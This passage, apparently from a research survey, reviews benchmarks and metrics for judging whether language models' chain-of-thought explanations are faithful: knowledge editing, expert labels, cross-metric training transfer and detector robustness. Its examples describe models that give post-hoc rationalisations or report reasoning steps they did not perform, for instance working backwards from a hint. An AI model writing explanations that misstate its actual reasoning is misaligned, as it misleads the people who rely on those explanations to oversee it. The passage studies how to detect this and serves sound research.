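Even a good perplexity result is weak evidence that an edit worked. If the prompt states that Khan had seven children, an explanation that repeats the number will have lower perplexity whether or not the number affected the answer. The model might answer "yes" because it learned in training that Khan has an enormous number of living descendants. Neither explanation would then be faithful, so there would be no correct way to rank the two.

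The best scores also depended on how the tester made the edit. When MEMIT changed Qwen's parameters, the score for filler tokens on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.459, and the score for early answering fell from 0.752 to 0.484. Zaman and Srivastava report a strong correlation between scores under the two editing methods, 0.91 on this task. But that figure depends heavily on the two yes-or-no metrics, which score close to zero under both methods. Across the other six rows of the table, the correlation is about −0.37.

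Another limitation is that the tested models didn't write the explanations in the main experiments. The researchers produced them, partly with GPT-4o, to make sure each one contained the relevant fact. When Qwen wrote its own explanations for fact-checking, filler tokens scored 0.475 and early answering 0.504. This setup is closer to real use, but its labels are less certain because on some tasks the model's explanations often left out the edited fact.

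### Labels from experts

In October 2025, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, took a different approach and had people label real chains. Four models answered questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine, which produced 1,183 labelled chains. Two experts on language model reasoning worked through them in three rounds:

1. Each expert labelled every chain alone, with a level of confidence and a reason for any verdict of "unfaithful".
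2. The two discussed the chains on which they disagreed or felt unsure.
3. They checked each other's labels against a list of eight warning signs and discarded any chain on which they still disagreed.

The experts judged 389 chains unfaithful. The most common warning signs were skipped steps and explanations that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others. Agreement between the experts was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. But this was measured after discussion and the removal of unresolved cases, so it doesn't show how often two people would independently reach the same verdict.

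The experts saw only text, which is an obvious objection in line with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement. Shen and colleagues accept that a model's internal reasoning can't be observed and offer the warning signs as a practical substitute. Their instructions at least separate faithfulness from correctness, since a chain with errors can still count as faithful.

Looking for warning signs, such as skipped steps, can misjudge faithfulness in both directions. A model that recalls an answer and writes it down without working it out has skipped steps, but its chain may accurately record what it did. The trigonometry derivation, in which the model worked backwards from a hint, is unfaithful but might show no warning signs.

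In one labelled example, the question asks for an ethnic group whose members love dancing. Three of the four options name the Irish or people of Irish descent, and the model discusses all four before picking one of those three. The experts marked the chain unfaithful, giving the reason "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". They may be right, but readers can't tell from the text when the model settled on its answer, which early answering would at least test directly.

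The labels also partly track whether the answers are right. The experts judged 52 percent of chains with wrong answers to be unfaithful, compared with 23 percent of those with right answers.

Shen and colleagues then compared eleven detection methods with the labels. Five of these alter something and test whether the answer changes. The table shows their agreement with the experts, again as Cohen's kappa, over 16 combinations of model and subject.

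| What the tester alters | Average agreement | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds mistakes to the chain | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| Rewords the chain | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.36 |
| Removes steps | 0.09 | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| Cuts the chain short | 0.06 | −0.15 | 0.39 |
| Shuffles the answer options | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.23 |

Agreement was below zero in 23 of the 80 results. It was best for added mistakes in algebra, where each step usually depends on the one before. Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods are informative only when the altered step matters causally.

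The tests and the experts assessed different things, so the figures in the table are not error rates. For example, a model asked for 2 + 3 gives the same answer however its chain is changed, so the tests would flag the chain, but an expert who read "2 + 3 = 5" would have no reason to flag it.

Benchmarks differ in how they test "paraphrasing", so their results are not comparable. Lanham and colleagues preserve the meaning of the chain when they reword it, and Zaman and Srivastava score a chain as more faithful if the answer stays the same. Shen and colleagues' rewording may distort or even reverse the meaning, and they treat an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness.

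A language model that judged the whole chain agreed with the experts much more closely, with a kappa of 0.30 to 0.67 on logic and algebra. But its prompt described the same two categories of unfaithful reasoning that the experts had used, in similar words. The result shows that a language model can apply the experts' criteria to a text, but it is not evidence that those criteria identify what happened inside the model that wrote the text.

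### Testing metrics against each other

Without labels, researchers can still check whether metrics agree on which of two models is more faithful. In Jia and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-8B and a distilled DeepSeek model, the necessity measure that blocks attention to the chain of thought ranked the two in the reverse of the expected order. The difference between the models was statistically significant on this measure, as it was on the measures that ranked them as expected.

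A statistically significant difference between the two models' scores is weak evidence that a measure can tell faithful from unfaithful explanations. With enough chains from each model, scores that depended only on chain length or the model's confidence could also differ significantly. Testing more models, rather than more chains from the same two, would solve this.

The choice of measure mattered because Jia and colleagues then used the gradient measures as their main way to evaluate four new training methods. Two of these methods limit how much training can strengthen the direct connection from prompt to answer. One of the gradient measures is the prompt's share of the answer's sensitivity, so the two methods might improve it fairly directly. Jia and colleagues also report how the trained models behave, which is a more independent check.

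In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to test whether several metrics measure one underlying quality. If they do, a model that improves on one metric should improve on the others.

1. Have the model write several chains for each question, and score them with one metric.
2. Train the model to imitate the highest-scoring chain, or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.
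3. Score the trained model's chains with the other metrics, and subtract the original model's scores.

They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of questions. They left out the hint test because its results depend heavily on how the tester recognises an acknowledgement. Among the four metrics based on changing the chain, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on elementary science questions and in 51 of 72 on logic questions. If scores were equally likely to improve or worsen, we would expect about 36 improvements on each set. The metrics therefore have something in common, but improving one does not reliably improve another.

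Some of the conflict probably comes from how the tests are scored. A model scores higher on the adding-mistakes test if its answer changes when the chain does, but it is supposed to score higher on the paraphrasing test if its answer stays the same. A model that became less sensitive to any edit could therefore improve on paraphrasing and get worse on adding mistakes.

Transfer was more consistent after training on the parametric test, which makes the model unlearn one step at a time. This training improved the contextual metrics in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic. Training on a contextual metric improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases, but by very different amounts. On the science questions, training on the filler-token metric raised the parametric score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 83 percent of the gain from training on that score directly.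 Training on the added-mistakes metric raised it much less.

Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the better target for training, which is reasonable if the aim is to raise scores on many tests. This doesn't show that the parametric test is the most accurate, because training could promote some other quality that several metrics reward. For example, Sun and colleagues found that parametric training made chains state more facts explicitly. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the study, concludes more generally that no single metric is sufficient for every task.

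### Verdicts under changed conditions

A metric that works in one setting may fail in another. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors, which are classifiers trained on labelled chains to predict whether a new chain is faithful. Its 14,996 chains came from 750 questions, each under ten conditions, including a reworded chain, a hint in a different format and a translation into another language.

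Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen faithful chain above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counting as half. Unlike diagnosticity, AUROC doesn't require the two chains to explain the same answer, and it treats ties differently. Five existing kinds of detector scored 0.77 to 0.85 under the conditions they were trained on, but only 0.48 to 0.72 on new subjects, models or languages. The detector that scored highest under its training conditions, which uses the model's responses to edited chains, fell the most, from 0.85 to between 0.57 and 0.64.

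Mohammad and colleagues also prove that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. Let m be the distance between a chain's score and the cut-off for "faithful". Suppose that an irrelevant change, such as new formatting, moves the score by an amount b, up or down with equal probability. Then

share of verdicts that flip ≥ ½ · P(|m| ≤ b)

If the distances are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and b is 0.1, at least 19 percent of verdicts will flip. AUROC doesn't measure this risk, because it depends on the order of all the scores, not on how many lie close to the cut-off.

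In the paper's own figures, random variation between training runs accounts for over 80 percent of the instability in only one of the six detectors. In the other five, it accounts for 27 to 30 percent, and the changed conditions account for the rest. The paper nevertheless attributes over 80 percent of the detectors' instability to random variation. If that were correct, averaging several runs would be the obvious remedy.

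The sixth detector, SIFT, is the paper's own and reads the model's internal states as the model writes the chain. Its accuracy dropped the least under new conditions, from 0.75 to between 0.65 and 0.71, but it gave no verdict on 51 percent of chains. It scored 0.72 on a combined measure of stability and sensitivity, compared with 0.71 for an average of four copies of an older detector.

Another of the paper's theorems applies to every test that only changes text and observes the output. Such a test computes a score g(R), where R is the model's complete set of responses to the changes. A model with faithful explanations and one with unfaithful explanations must therefore get the same score if they have the same R. For example, one model may add 2 and 3 and report the addition, while another recalls the answer and reports an addition it didn't perform. If both answer 5 however the tester edits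 the chain of thought, no analysis of those answers can tell the models apart. The theorem follows almost immediately from the definition, but it makes precise Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure self-consistency. A wider range of changes or an examination of the models' internal states might still reveal a difference.

### What each kind of ground truth guarantees

Each source of labels settles one question and leaves others open.

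| Ground truth | What the tester knows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Edited knowledge | Which fact each version of the model received | Whether the model used that fact |
| Expert labels | Which visible flaws the experts agreed on | How the model reached its answer |
| Planted cues | That the cue changed the answer, apart from chance switches | How it did so, and what else mattered |
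| Synthetic rules | Which demonstration a solver without preferences needs | Whether this model needed it |

Of the four, only edited knowledge supplies a matched pair of explanations for a single answer, which diagnosticity requires. However, a model may not use the edited knowledge. Expert labels can be applied to chains that models wrote in ordinary use, but they provide the least information about the model's computation.

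Planted cues give good evidence of what influenced an answer. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that leaving out the cue doesn't prove a chain of thought false. In synthetic puzzles like Ye and colleagues', the rules logically determine which demonstration is decisive, but a model with a strong default may not have needed that demonstration.

Controls can partly substitute for labels. Wang and colleagues had no chains of known faithfulness when they tested the effect of removing the concepts that a direct answer and a chain share. As a control, they removed unshared concepts with the same combined strength in the model's internal states, which had almost no effect. Removing extra unshared concepts along with the shared ones added almost nothing to the effect of removing the shared ones alone. These results make it likely that the shared concepts drive the answer,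 whether or not the written chain is truthful.

The benchmarks with edited knowledge and expert labels cover chains of thought and free-text explanations, not demonstrations, so a metric's results on them don't show whether a method can identify the demonstration from which a model learned its task. The evidence on that question comes from tests with synthetic rules and, to a lesser extent, from tests with misleading patterns planted in demonstrations.

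The idea behind the edited models could be extended to in-context learning. Suppose two prompts both contain "aa → aaaa", but the first also maps "vvv" to five v's and the second maps it to six. The first prompt teaches the model to add two letters, and the second teaches it to double the number of letters. Asked about "hh", the model should answer "hhhh" in both cases. The explanation "add two letters" would be faithful after the first prompt and unfaithful after the second, which provides the kind of pair needed to measure diagnosticity.

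The tester could confirm that the model had picked up different rules by also asking about "i", which should become "iii" after the first prompt and "ii" after the second. Even then, the model might answer "hhhh" by imitating the line with "aa", without using either rule.
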